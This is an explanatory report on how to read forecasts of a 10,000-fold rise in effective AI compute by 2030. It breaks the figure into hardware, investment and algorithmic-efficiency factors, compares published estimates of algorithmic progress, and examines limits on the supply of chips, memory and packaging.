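# Uncertainty in forecasting AI progress: planning for a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute by 2030

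## What does a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute mean, and where does the figure come from?

Effective compute measures how much useful computing goes into artificial intelligence (AI). It combines the amount of arithmetic computers perform with the efficiency with which AI methods turn it into ability. Both have grown fast for more than a decade, so a forecaster who tracks only one will miss much of the progress. A company can build a better system by buying more chips or by finding a method that needs fewer of them, and the large AI companies do both.

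*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., June 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, projected that effective compute would grow by a factor of 10,000 by the end of the decade if AI development met no major blockers. A blocker is anything that would hold growth well below its past rate, such as a shortage of power, chips, money or data, or a decision to slow down. A later version of the report gives the factor as 1,000. A utility or a government would plan quite differently for the two numbers.

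### Training, inference and the units

An AI model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers. A training run is the computation that produces a model. Computers feed the model text, images or practice problems, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjust the numbers slightly, repeating these steps for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model to answer questions or do tasks. Training and inference need much the same chips, so developers have to divide their chips between the two. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many developers now use extra computing power during inference, which lets a model work longer on a hard problem.

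The unit of computing is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. The total computing used in a training run is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. The totals are so large that people write them in shorthand, where 2e25 means a 2 followed by 25 zeros.

One training run shows how the units relate. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, looked at Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips over 72 days. An H100 can do about 1e15 FLOP per second at the precision Meta used. If every chip had run at that rate the whole time, the total would have been about 1e26 FLOP. The run took about 4e25 FLOP, or about 40% of that, because chips spend a lot of their time waiting for data and for each other.

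Each H100 can draw up to 1,700 watts of electricity, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so Meta's 16,000 chips needed about 27 million watts of capacity. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, and would run nearly 600,000 H100s.

Companies own many kinds of chips, so analysts add them up in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a regularly updated dashboard, lists Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest known AI data center in November 2026, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The largest sites were then approaching a gigawatt each, about what a million American homes use. A gigawatt could power far fewer than 1.5 million actual H100s, but newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

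### From physical to effective compute

All of the above is physical compute, meaning computing that somebody performs or installs. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods reduce the physical compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen starting date.

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips. Two years later, it trains another for the same length of time on 40,000 chips of the same kind, using new methods that reach the same performance with a third of the computing. With 4 times the chips and 3 times the efficiency, the second model has 12 times the effective compute of the first. The company would have needed 120,000 chips to get the second model with the old methods.

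The 12 describes an equivalent amount of compute. Nobody performs the extra operations, and the figure doesn't mean that the new model is 12 times as good at anything. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates the idea with a graph that has training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical. More compute moves a developer to the right along a rising line, while a better method shifts the whole line to the left, so that the same capability takes less compute. The size of that shift is the efficiency gain.

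Because the quantities multiply, people in this field tend to count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A 10,000-fold increase is four orders of magnitude.

### The DeepMind figure and its two versions

*From AGI to ASI* is mostly about something other than compute. Genewein and colleagues ask how AI might develop from artificial general intelligence, which they define as a system with at least median human performance on a very broad set of cognitive tasks, to superintelligence, a system that outperforms thousands of human experts working together for years. The growth figure comes up where they discuss how to navigate the uncertainty, and it rests on an annual rate that they attribute to Epoch AI. A footnote gives the arithmetic:

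1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

The 1.5 is the yearly growth in how much computing a dollar buys, the 2.5 is the yearly growth in spending on compute, and the 3 is the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency. Their product, 11.25, is rounded down to tenfold growth a year.

The factors for hardware and investment are easy to find elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, and its 2024 study of scaling put growth in spending on training runs at about 2.5-fold a year. The factor for algorithms is much less certain, and researchers' estimates of it vary widely.

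Over four years, better hardware contributes a factor of about 5, investment a factor of 39 and algorithms a factor of 81. Hardware and investment together increase physical compute about 200-fold, and algorithms bring the increase in effective compute to about 16,000-fold. Rounding annual growth down to tenfold lowers the four-year total by more than a third, to 10,000. The forecast requires spending to grow 39-fold in four years and researchers to keep finding a threefold improvement every year, but it doesn't require anything close to 10,000 times as many chips.

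The first version of the report, dated 12 June 2026, gives a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute by the end of the decade. The version current in November 2026 gives a 1,000-fold increase, although the glossary in both versions puts growth at about tenfold a year.

At that rate, effective compute grows tenfold each year, so the total depends heavily on the start and end dates. Growth from December 2026 comes to 1,000-fold by December 2029 and 10,000-fold by December 2030. "The end of the decade" can mean either date, depending on whether the decade began in 2020 or 2021. Counting from June 2026, when the report came out, gives about 3,200-fold for the earlier date and 32,000-fold for the later one. Both published figures fit the same tenfold rate, so the change from 10,000 to 1,000 is not by itself evidence that anything in AI has slowed down.

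### An older 10,000 that means something else

In August 2024 Epoch AI forecast that a single training run of 2e29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the roughly 2e25 FLOP used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

The 2024 figure counts only physical compute, and it compares a single training run in 2030 with GPT-4's. The researchers asked how large a run would be feasible given the supply of power, chips and data, and the unavoidable delays in passing signals between chips. They concluded that the existing trend of about fourfold growth a year could continue to the end of the decade. The chips for such a run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and the researchers left open whether anyone would pay. They chose GPT-4 as the baseline because it had taken about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote rudimentary text, so readers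 could picture another jump of the same size. The same 2030 run would be only 4,000 times as large as the largest runs of mid-2024, which used about 5e25 FLOP.

The two forecasts are far apart when put on the same scale. If algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year for the seven years from 2023 to 2030, it would improve by a factor of about 2,200. Epoch AI's hypothetical run would then have more than 20 million times the effective compute of GPT-4. The 10,000-fold increase in the DeepMind report includes only a 100-fold to 200-fold increase in physical compute. Anyone who reads the DeepMind figure as a forecast of chips or electricity will overestimate the increase by a factor of 50 or more.

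(There is also a 10,000 that has already happened. By the reckoning of Epoch AI, the physical compute behind the leading language models has grown by about that factor since 2020.)

### Where the idea came from

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives an early and careful account of effective compute. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, wanted to separate progress in methods from progress in hardware. They started with AlexNet, the 2012 program that began the current wave of interest in neural networks, and measured how little compute later programs needed to match its score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The requirement had fallen 25-fold by 2018 and 44-fold by 2019. From 2012 to 2018, the physical compute used in the largest AI experiments grew 300,000-fold. They multiplied this by the 25-fold efficiency gain to get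 a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute.

Hernandez and Brown had to explain what such a product could mean, since nobody had trained AlexNet with millions of times the computing. They imagined scaling up the models of 2012 until they reached the capabilities of 2018, with more compute, more data, more parameters and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that." Effective compute measures how much less compute the real 2018 models needed than these scaled-up models would have. Hernandez and Brown called this part of the paper more speculative. They also thought the 25-fold figure was probably too low, because it leaves out the advances that first make a capability possible.

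Tom Davidson turned the idea into a forecasting model in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. For the largest training run, he wrote effective compute as a product of three quantities:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

These are the same three terms as in the DeepMind footnote. Because they multiply, their growth rates (in orders of magnitude a year) add. Davidson wanted to know how long AI would take to get from being able to do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy to being able to do all of them. His best guess was that this would take four orders of magnitude more effective compute, which is also a 10,000-fold increase, but this one measures the gap between two levels of ability and doesn't specify a date. He thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible.

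The idea reached a much wider public through Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, in the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI*. He estimated growth in orders of magnitude, with physical compute and algorithms each adding about half an order of magnitude a year. He expected effective compute to grow about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, through the end of 2027. Those annual rates give only a 10,000-fold increase over four years. The larger figure fits the upper part of his range, where a chip cluster costing more than $100 billion adds nearly three orders of magnitude and algorithms add two. He excluded other improvements, such as giving models tools or letting them reason step by step, which he treated as separate gains in usefulness.

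### What a forecaster has to fix first

A growth factor for effective compute is meaningful only if the forecaster specifies the baseline date, whether the factor covers one training run or all AI computing, and how to measure gains in algorithms. People often leave out all three.

The choice of baseline year affects the measured amount of effective compute as well as the calendar arithmetic above. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten FLOP with 2020 software. The same training run on the same machines can therefore count as ten times as much effective compute against a 2020 baseline as against a 2025 baseline.

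Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The largest runs can outpace the supply of chips for a while, because developers train for longer and put a bigger share of the world's chips into one run, but they can't do so indefinitely. In the simple version of Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy, growth in the largest run slows from about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year to about 0.4 once that share can no longer rise. A forecast for the largest run also leaves out inference, and Epoch AI has argued that developers should give inference about as much computing as training. Someone planning a power grid needs the total for all AI computing, while the largest run matters more for predicting how capable the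 best model will be.

Even the cleanest measurement of algorithmic progress depends on small choices. The 44-fold gain since AlexNet is based on the original model's 90 passes through its training images, but it had reached almost all of its final accuracy after 62. Hernandez and Brown noted that the gain would have been 30-fold if training had stopped there. The uncertainty is far wider for today's language models. *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the gain at around 10-fold a year, counting better training data as well as better algorithms, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold.

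The table runs the same multiplication under different choices.

| What grows | Factor a year | After three years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate used by Genewein and colleagues, rounded | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| The same rate before rounding | 11.25 | 1,400 | 16,000 |
| All AI chips sold (2.5), algorithms at 3 | 7.5 | 420 | 3,200 |
| Largest training runs (5), algorithms at 3 | 15 | 3,400 | 51,000 |
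| Hardware and investment as in the footnote (3.75), algorithms at 10 | 37.5 | 53,000 | 2 million |

If algorithms improved 50-fold a year, the top of that 80% range, the last row would pass a billion after four years, a number that probably no longer describes anything. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that some comparisons between old and new methods give an astronomical factor without much meaning. In those cases, they recommended looking at the whole curve of performance against compute instead of a single multiplier.

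## How fast are AI algorithms becoming more efficient?

Analysts can track growth in hardware and spending through chip specifications, prices and company accounts, but no such records exist for algorithms. Researchers instead compare old models with new ones and estimate how much of the improvement extra computing does not explain. Their estimates vary a lot with the models they choose and with what they count as an algorithm. Genewein and colleagues assume a threefold gain a year in their growth calculation, but elsewhere in the same report they cite an estimate of about sixfold. Using sixfold would have raised the product of their three growth factors from 11.25 to 22.5 a year, or to about 256,000 over four years.

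The most direct test would be to build the scaled-up old models that Hernandez and Brown imagined, but researchers have done this only at small scale. For large models, they rely on indirect methods.

### A trend line through eleven years of models

The usual figure of threefold a year goes back to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, each with a known size, a known amount of training text and a score on a standard collection of text. The score is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates the loss to the resources behind a model:

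L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), D is the amount of training text, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The other letters are constants to fit.

Ho and colleagues added time to this formula by assuming that better methods multiply the effective size of a model and the effective amount of text, each by its own constant factor every year. Under this assumption, a 2023 model behaves like a larger model trained on more text with older methods. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two yearly factors multiply into one factor for compute. They tried about 90 variants of the formula and compared how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit.

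In the study's preferred variant, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This equals a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Epoch AI later used updated data and reported a range of 1.5 to 64 for the same study.

The trend compounds to a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues were wary of that number because they saw no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. Better methods and bigger computers also arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is false. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction. According to Epoch AI's account of the criticism, efficiency growth might be as much as nine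 times slower than the study found.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dropped that assumption and estimated efficiency separately for each major company. They used the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Progress shared across the field reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. Individual models varied much more. Even after adjusting for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, so a few unusual models can substantially change an estimated trend.

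### Putting many tests on one scale

Loss on a collection of text is a poor guide to whether a model can write software, and a test with a percentage score stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by joining 38 benchmarks (standard tests of AI) into a single scale. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α, such that

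score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test scores 50%. Many models took several of the same tests, so the fit can link an old, easy test to a new, hard one even if no model took both.

They then related capability to training compute F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. Measuring k requires models of different sizes built with the same methods. Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three such families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

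The value of k, which relates compute to capability, comes from twelve models from one company but is applied to everyone else's models too. Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in it greatly change the estimated rate of progress. Estimating k from the Llama family alone gives efficiency gains of 5-fold a year, while Llama 2 gives 4-fold and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. With the statistical error for each, the range is from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

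Another estimate is based on the models that used the best methods for their date, whether or not they were the most capable. The result is an efficiency gain of about 9-fold a year, with a range of 3- to 40-fold.

### Working backwards from prices

Developers often keep their training compute secret, but they have to publish their prices. When the price of a given level of performance falls, better algorithms are probably part of the reason. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens (pieces of text) in each model's input and output by the lowest available price, because newer models often cost less per token but use many more tokens. They had 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 21 prices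 for software engineering.

Researchers fitted the price of AI models against their benchmark scores and the date, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The price of a fixed score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, partly because hardware got cheaper and profit margins shrank. To remove the effect of margins, they looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition keeps prices close to cost. After they also divided out the improvement in hardware, about 3-fold a year remained for algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which pools several estimates of efficiency, puts the improvement for GPQA Diamond at 3.22-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

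The rate of improvement depends heavily on the level of performance. Prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA scores, but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. But the cost of running the best available model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year as models grew and ran longer on each problem.

Prices measure the efficiency of inference, and a developer can make inference cheaper without lowering the cost of the next large training run. Developers usually do this through distillation, in which they train a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model is cheap to run, but someone has to train the large one first. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the inference trend to distillation. It argues that three estimates agree only by accident, because they describe different things: the 8-month halving time, a guess of about 4-fold a year by Dario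 Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and the 3-fold figure from prices.

### Why published rates run from 3 to 60

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports published estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The low figure is the 2024 trend line. The high figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), which used models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of capability levels, Scher tracked the least training compute anyone had used to reach that level and measured how fast this minimum fell. A weighted average across the levels gave 57-fold a year, which Scher rounded to 60, and the median was 16-fold. Rates for single levels ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

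Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the paper that joined the benchmarks together, objected that a method with results so far apart is unreliable. (When they compared forecasts, though, the two were close. For one capability level, Scher expected the compute requirement to fall 20-fold in a year, and Shah expected about 13-fold.)

Much of the gap between 3 and 60 comes from measuring different kinds of progress. Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can distill the leader's model and already know that the capability is possible. Mertens and colleagues found a similar split. Major developers cut the compute needed for a modest score 50-fold in about two years, while 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models came from their large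 training compute. Forecasting what the best models will do in 2030 therefore requires the frontier rate, not the catch-up rate of 60.

The estimates also cover different stages of training. The 2024 study looked only at pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Scher's models include gains from post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason step by step. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models were equivalent to a roughly 10-fold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests. These models also use more compute during inference, which a measure based on training compute leaves out, so part of their apparent gain in efficiency comes from shifting compute from training to inference.

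Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithms become 10 times as efficient each year. It points out that at this rate, the methods behind the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although the two designs don't look that different. Better training text may account for much of the gain in efficiency, as Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*.

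Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a public model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models with different combinations of the two, using up to 1e19 FLOP. The newest text gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency over the oldest, while the newest recipe gave only a 3.7-fold gain. Changing both together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, about half the usual rate. They warn that small models benefit more from carefully chosen text than large ones do, and that some improvements don't show up in runs this small.

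The source of a gain, whether better network design or cleaner text, doesn't matter to a forecast of effective compute as long as the gain continues. But gains from cleaner text may not continue, because most of the text collections in this experiment were different selections from the same scrape of the web, and developers can only improve the selection so far.

### Gains that depend on scale

All the yearly rates above rest on the assumption that a new method improves efficiency by the same factor for small and huge models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain by experiment and found that this assumption doesn't hold.

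The researchers began with a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and undid its improvements one at a time, including the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters) and the way the network keeps track of word order. Most had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the gain from switching to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older type of network, multiply to 21.7-fold. When the researchers measured all the changes together, the gain was 7.9-fold. Including other researchers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000.

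Researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. By contrast, the gap between a modern Transformer and one without the main improvements since 2017 stayed about the same at every size.

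The study found one other efficiency gain that grows with scale. Until 2022, developers followed a rule that made their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. A better rule then replaced it, which improved efficiency a little in small runs and more in large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3e22 FLOP, their figure for the training compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the switch to Transformers improves efficiency 352-fold, a better balance between model size and amount of training text improves it 3.7-fold, and all other changes improve it 2.6-fold. The total gain is about 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two improvements depend on scale and make up 88% of the total, measured in orders of magnitude. For someone training at 1e16 FLOP, the gain over the same period might be only 20-fold.

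The choice of baseline can also create or remove a trend. If a developer trains ever larger models with the same modern method, the method appears to improve by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as the models grow. The method's advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2-fold, so measuring against that baseline shows no improvement.

There are good reasons to doubt the exact numbers. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs stopped short of 1e17 FLOP, so the curves are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. The result is sensitive to the slope of the LSTM curve, and tuning the old networks more carefully might narrow the gap. The experiments also leave out better data and everything since 2023, including the training of reasoning models. Epoch AI adds that models improved in the year before its February 2026 article without much growth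 in training compute, which is hard to explain if nearly all gains need scale. Still, the finding that the curves have different slopes rests on direct measurement, and in 2024 Ho and colleagues had already named scale dependence as a weakness of their own 22,000 figure.

### What this does to the multiplication

Multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency makes sense only if the efficiency gain is the same at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the multiplicative model misspecified and offers an extreme alternative, in which capability equals A × T as long as the level of the algorithms, A, is smaller than training compute, T. Once A reaches T, better algorithms add nothing until T grows. With a fixed stock of chips, capability therefore stops rising at T².

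*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a milder example with invented numbers. In it, mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text, multiplies effective compute by 1.1 at 1e20 FLOP and by 4 at 1e25 FLOP. A developer who moves from the old design at the smaller scale to the new design at the larger one has 100,000 times the physical compute and 400,000 times the effective compute. Algorithms appear to have contributed a factor of 4, but adopting the new design without adding physical compute would have contributed only a factor of 1.1.

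The same problem affects any forecast that changes one factor and holds the others fixed. Researchers measured the 3-fold and 6-fold rates while training compute for notable models was growing about 4-fold a year. If compute keeps growing at that pace, the multiplication in the DeepMind footnote is reasonable, because the measured rates already include the contribution of scale. If a shortage of chips or power slows the growth of physical compute, algorithmic progress will probably slow too, and both factors will fall short of the forecast.

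Davidson thinks the error is small in practice. He is asking whether AI systems that do AI research could keep improving on a nearly fixed stock of chips, but his argument applies here too. He guesses that AI companies compare their algorithms from one year to the next. Suppose a company trains one model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3e25 FLOP in 2026, and the 2025 methods would have needed 1e26 FLOP to match the new model. The company reports a gain of 1e26/3e25, or about 3.3. To remove the effect of scale, it should test the 2026 methods at 1e25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5e25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the corrected gain is 2.5. The error comes from only one year's growth in compute, so it can't get very large.

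This is a fair reply for figures that companies calculate internally, if they do calculate them this way. It is less helpful for a trend line fitted across eleven years, during which training compute grew enormously. A small yearly error also compounds. Even with Davidson's hypothetical numbers, growing 3.3 times a year rather than 2.5 times makes the total about three times larger after four years.

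A more hopeful possibility is that researchers found methods that work best at large scale because the industry was scaling up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers who couldn't get more compute might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

### Dividing 10,000 between algorithms and physical compute

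The table shows how much physical compute would have to grow between December 2026 and December 2030 for effective compute to grow 10,000-fold. The figures are this report's own calculations, which treat physical compute and algorithmic efficiency as independent.

| Algorithmic gain a year | Algorithmic gain over four years | Growth in physical compute needed | Physical growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
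| 2 | 16 | 625 | 5 |
| 3 | 81 | 123 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 1,296 | 8 | 1.7 |

The last column is the tenfold yearly rate divided by the first column. It also applies to the later DeepMind figure of 1,000 if that figure covers three years, because the yearly rate would still be tenfold.

If algorithms improve 2-fold a year, physical compute has to grow 5-fold a year, as fast as the largest training runs have grown. If the world's total AI computing grew only 2.5-fold a year, like the computing power of the chips sold, algorithms would have to improve 4-fold a year. If algorithms improved 6-fold a year, far slower growth in chips would be enough, and at Epoch AI's best guess of 10-fold, the world would need no additional computing.

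The arithmetic is unreliable in that last case because algorithmic progress depends partly on growth in physical compute. Efficiency gains of 6-fold or 10-fold a year come from years in which developers were scaling up quickly, and they would be hard to sustain if physical compute grew only 1.7-fold a year or not at all. If physical compute grew 5-fold a year, methods that depend on scale would be more effective, so algorithmic efficiency would probably grow more than 2-fold a year. The physical growth needed is therefore more likely to be near the middle of the table than at either end.

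The range is still wide for anyone who has to order chips or build the power stations to run them. Suppose the industry wants a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute by the end of 2030, expects algorithms to improve 3-fold a year, and therefore expands physical compute 123-fold. Effective compute would grow only about 2,000-fold if algorithms improved 2-fold a year, but about 160,000-fold if they improved 6-fold a year.

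## Can chip supply, training data and training methods keep pace?

If algorithms improve threefold a year, physical compute has to grow about 3.3-fold a year for effective compute to rise 10,000-fold in four years. Chip sales are growing more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate. Its earlier estimate, using data through late 2025, was 3.3-fold, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Both estimates measure quarterly sales in H100-equivalents, but the earlier trend line starts in 2022 and includes the 2023 rush for Nvidia's H100, when growth reached about sixfold a year. Growth may have slowed a little more since 2024, but that slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only be a lull before the sales figures include Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

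Chip sales run ahead of use because buyers need weeks or months to install the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running. The total sold had tripled during the year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at that rate too.

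The biggest sites and the biggest training runs have grown faster. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity in one data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. Known construction plans fall somewhat behind this trend, which would reach about 5 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Meta's Hyperion, the largest site listed for that date, would have 3.7 million. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of four to six.

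The largest training run with a public estimate is still Grok 4's, at about 5e26 FLOP. xAI released that model in July 2025. Little public data exists on later closed models, so there have probably been larger runs whose size is not publicly known. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would put the largest run at about 5e27 FLOP in December 2026. Colossus 2, a single existing site with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, could complete a run of that size in about 100 days if its chips ran at 40% of their top speed, as Meta's did for Llama 3.1.

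### How a training run can outgrow the supply of chips

The two ways to do this, longer runs and a bigger share of the world's chips, both have limits.

Training runs have become about 20% longer each year since 2010, according to the 2024 study of scaling by Epoch AI, which thought that runs of more than a year were unlikely. A long run ties a developer to old methods. Suppose a company wants the best model it can have on a fixed date T, and has to use the chips and methods available when training starts. If these improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L (in years) delivers effective compute in proportion to

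L × e^(g(T − L))

This is largest when L = 1/g. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, g is about 2.3 and the best length is about five months. If the company can add chips during the run but can't change its algorithms, only algorithmic progress counts towards g. If that progress is threefold a year, g is about 1.1 and the best length is about 11 months. Developers can change some of their methods during a run, so these aren't strict limits, but they show why nobody plans a three-year run.

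The share of chips used in a single run has more room to grow. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, the industry will have sold about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, and a run on all of Colossus 2 would use about 3% of them. For its upper estimates, Epoch AI assumed that a single run could use up to 40% of the supply. Its best guess was that the best-equipped American company would have a third of the country's AI data center capacity and could put 80% of that into one run, for a share of 26%.

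If the largest training run lengthens from 100 days to 150 and its share of the chip supply rises from 3% to 10%, its compute can grow five times as much as the chip supply. With training compute growing fivefold a year and the chip supply 2.5-fold, the ratio between them doubles every year, so these changes would sustain the growth for a little over two years. An 11-month run with a 26% share would sustain it for nearly five years, but the company would have to leave its customers with a fifth of its chips for most of a year.

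At 2.5-fold a year, the world's total computing power rises 39-fold in four years. That is well short of the 123-fold rise needed for a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute if algorithms improve threefold a year. The largest training run could easily close that gap by lasting longer and using a bigger share of the world's computing power, but the total can grow 123-fold only if chip production speeds up.

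### Wafers, memory and packaging

Nvidia, Google and Amazon design AI chips, but TSMC, a manufacturer in Taiwan, makes nearly all of them. TSMC prints circuits onto silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into logic dies, which do the arithmetic. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that supply data fast enough to keep the logic dies busy. In the last step, advanced packaging, TSMC mounts logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC calls its version CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies are produced about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and packaged about 8 weeks before.

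The slowest of these steps limits the number of finished chips, and which step is slowest has changed several times. Packaging was the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD were using nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. After TSMC expanded that capacity, memory became the bottleneck. By the second half of 2025, the four companies were buying almost all of the world's HBM. They used only about 11% of the most advanced logic wafers, because phones and PCs need those too. An AI company that wanted more of these wafers could outbid a phone maker.

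AI companies can increase their supply by outbidding other buyers only while those buyers still have supply to give up. In May 2026, *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described logic wafers as one of the tightest constraints. TSMC's production lines for 3-nanometer chips, which include the newest AI chips, had gone from about 70% of capacity in early 2025 to above 100% at times, partly because TSMC was putting off maintenance. AI also accounted for most of the demand for DRAM, the ordinary memory that goes into HBM stacks, so AI companies could no longer double their supply by taking DRAM from everyone else.

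By late 2026, all three steps were short of capacity. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported shortages of packaging and both advanced types of wafer in September. According to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*, TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, told investors a month later that packaging still couldn't meet demand, although the company adds a lot of capacity every year.

Memory will probably stay in short supply the longest. SK hynix (2026) expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. The company said in an earnings call that its DRAM and HBM are "effectively sold out" through 2029, counting sales still under negotiation (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*). SK hynix has an incentive to predict a shortage, but its customers have signed long-term contracts for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, and its operating margin was 80% in the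 third quarter of 2026, which is hard to explain without a real shortage.

Sales grew 2.5-fold a year during the shortages, but the shortages mean that growth depends on how fast a few cautious manufacturers build factories. More than 20 significant companies made memory in the 1990s, and three main ones remain after repeated cycles of overbuilding and collapse. CNAS found that TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than they had in 2022, even though the AI boom had begun. Wei said of AI demand, "I'm also very nervous about it." A new chip factory takes two to four years or longer to build, so output through 2027 depends mostly on decisions these companies have already made.

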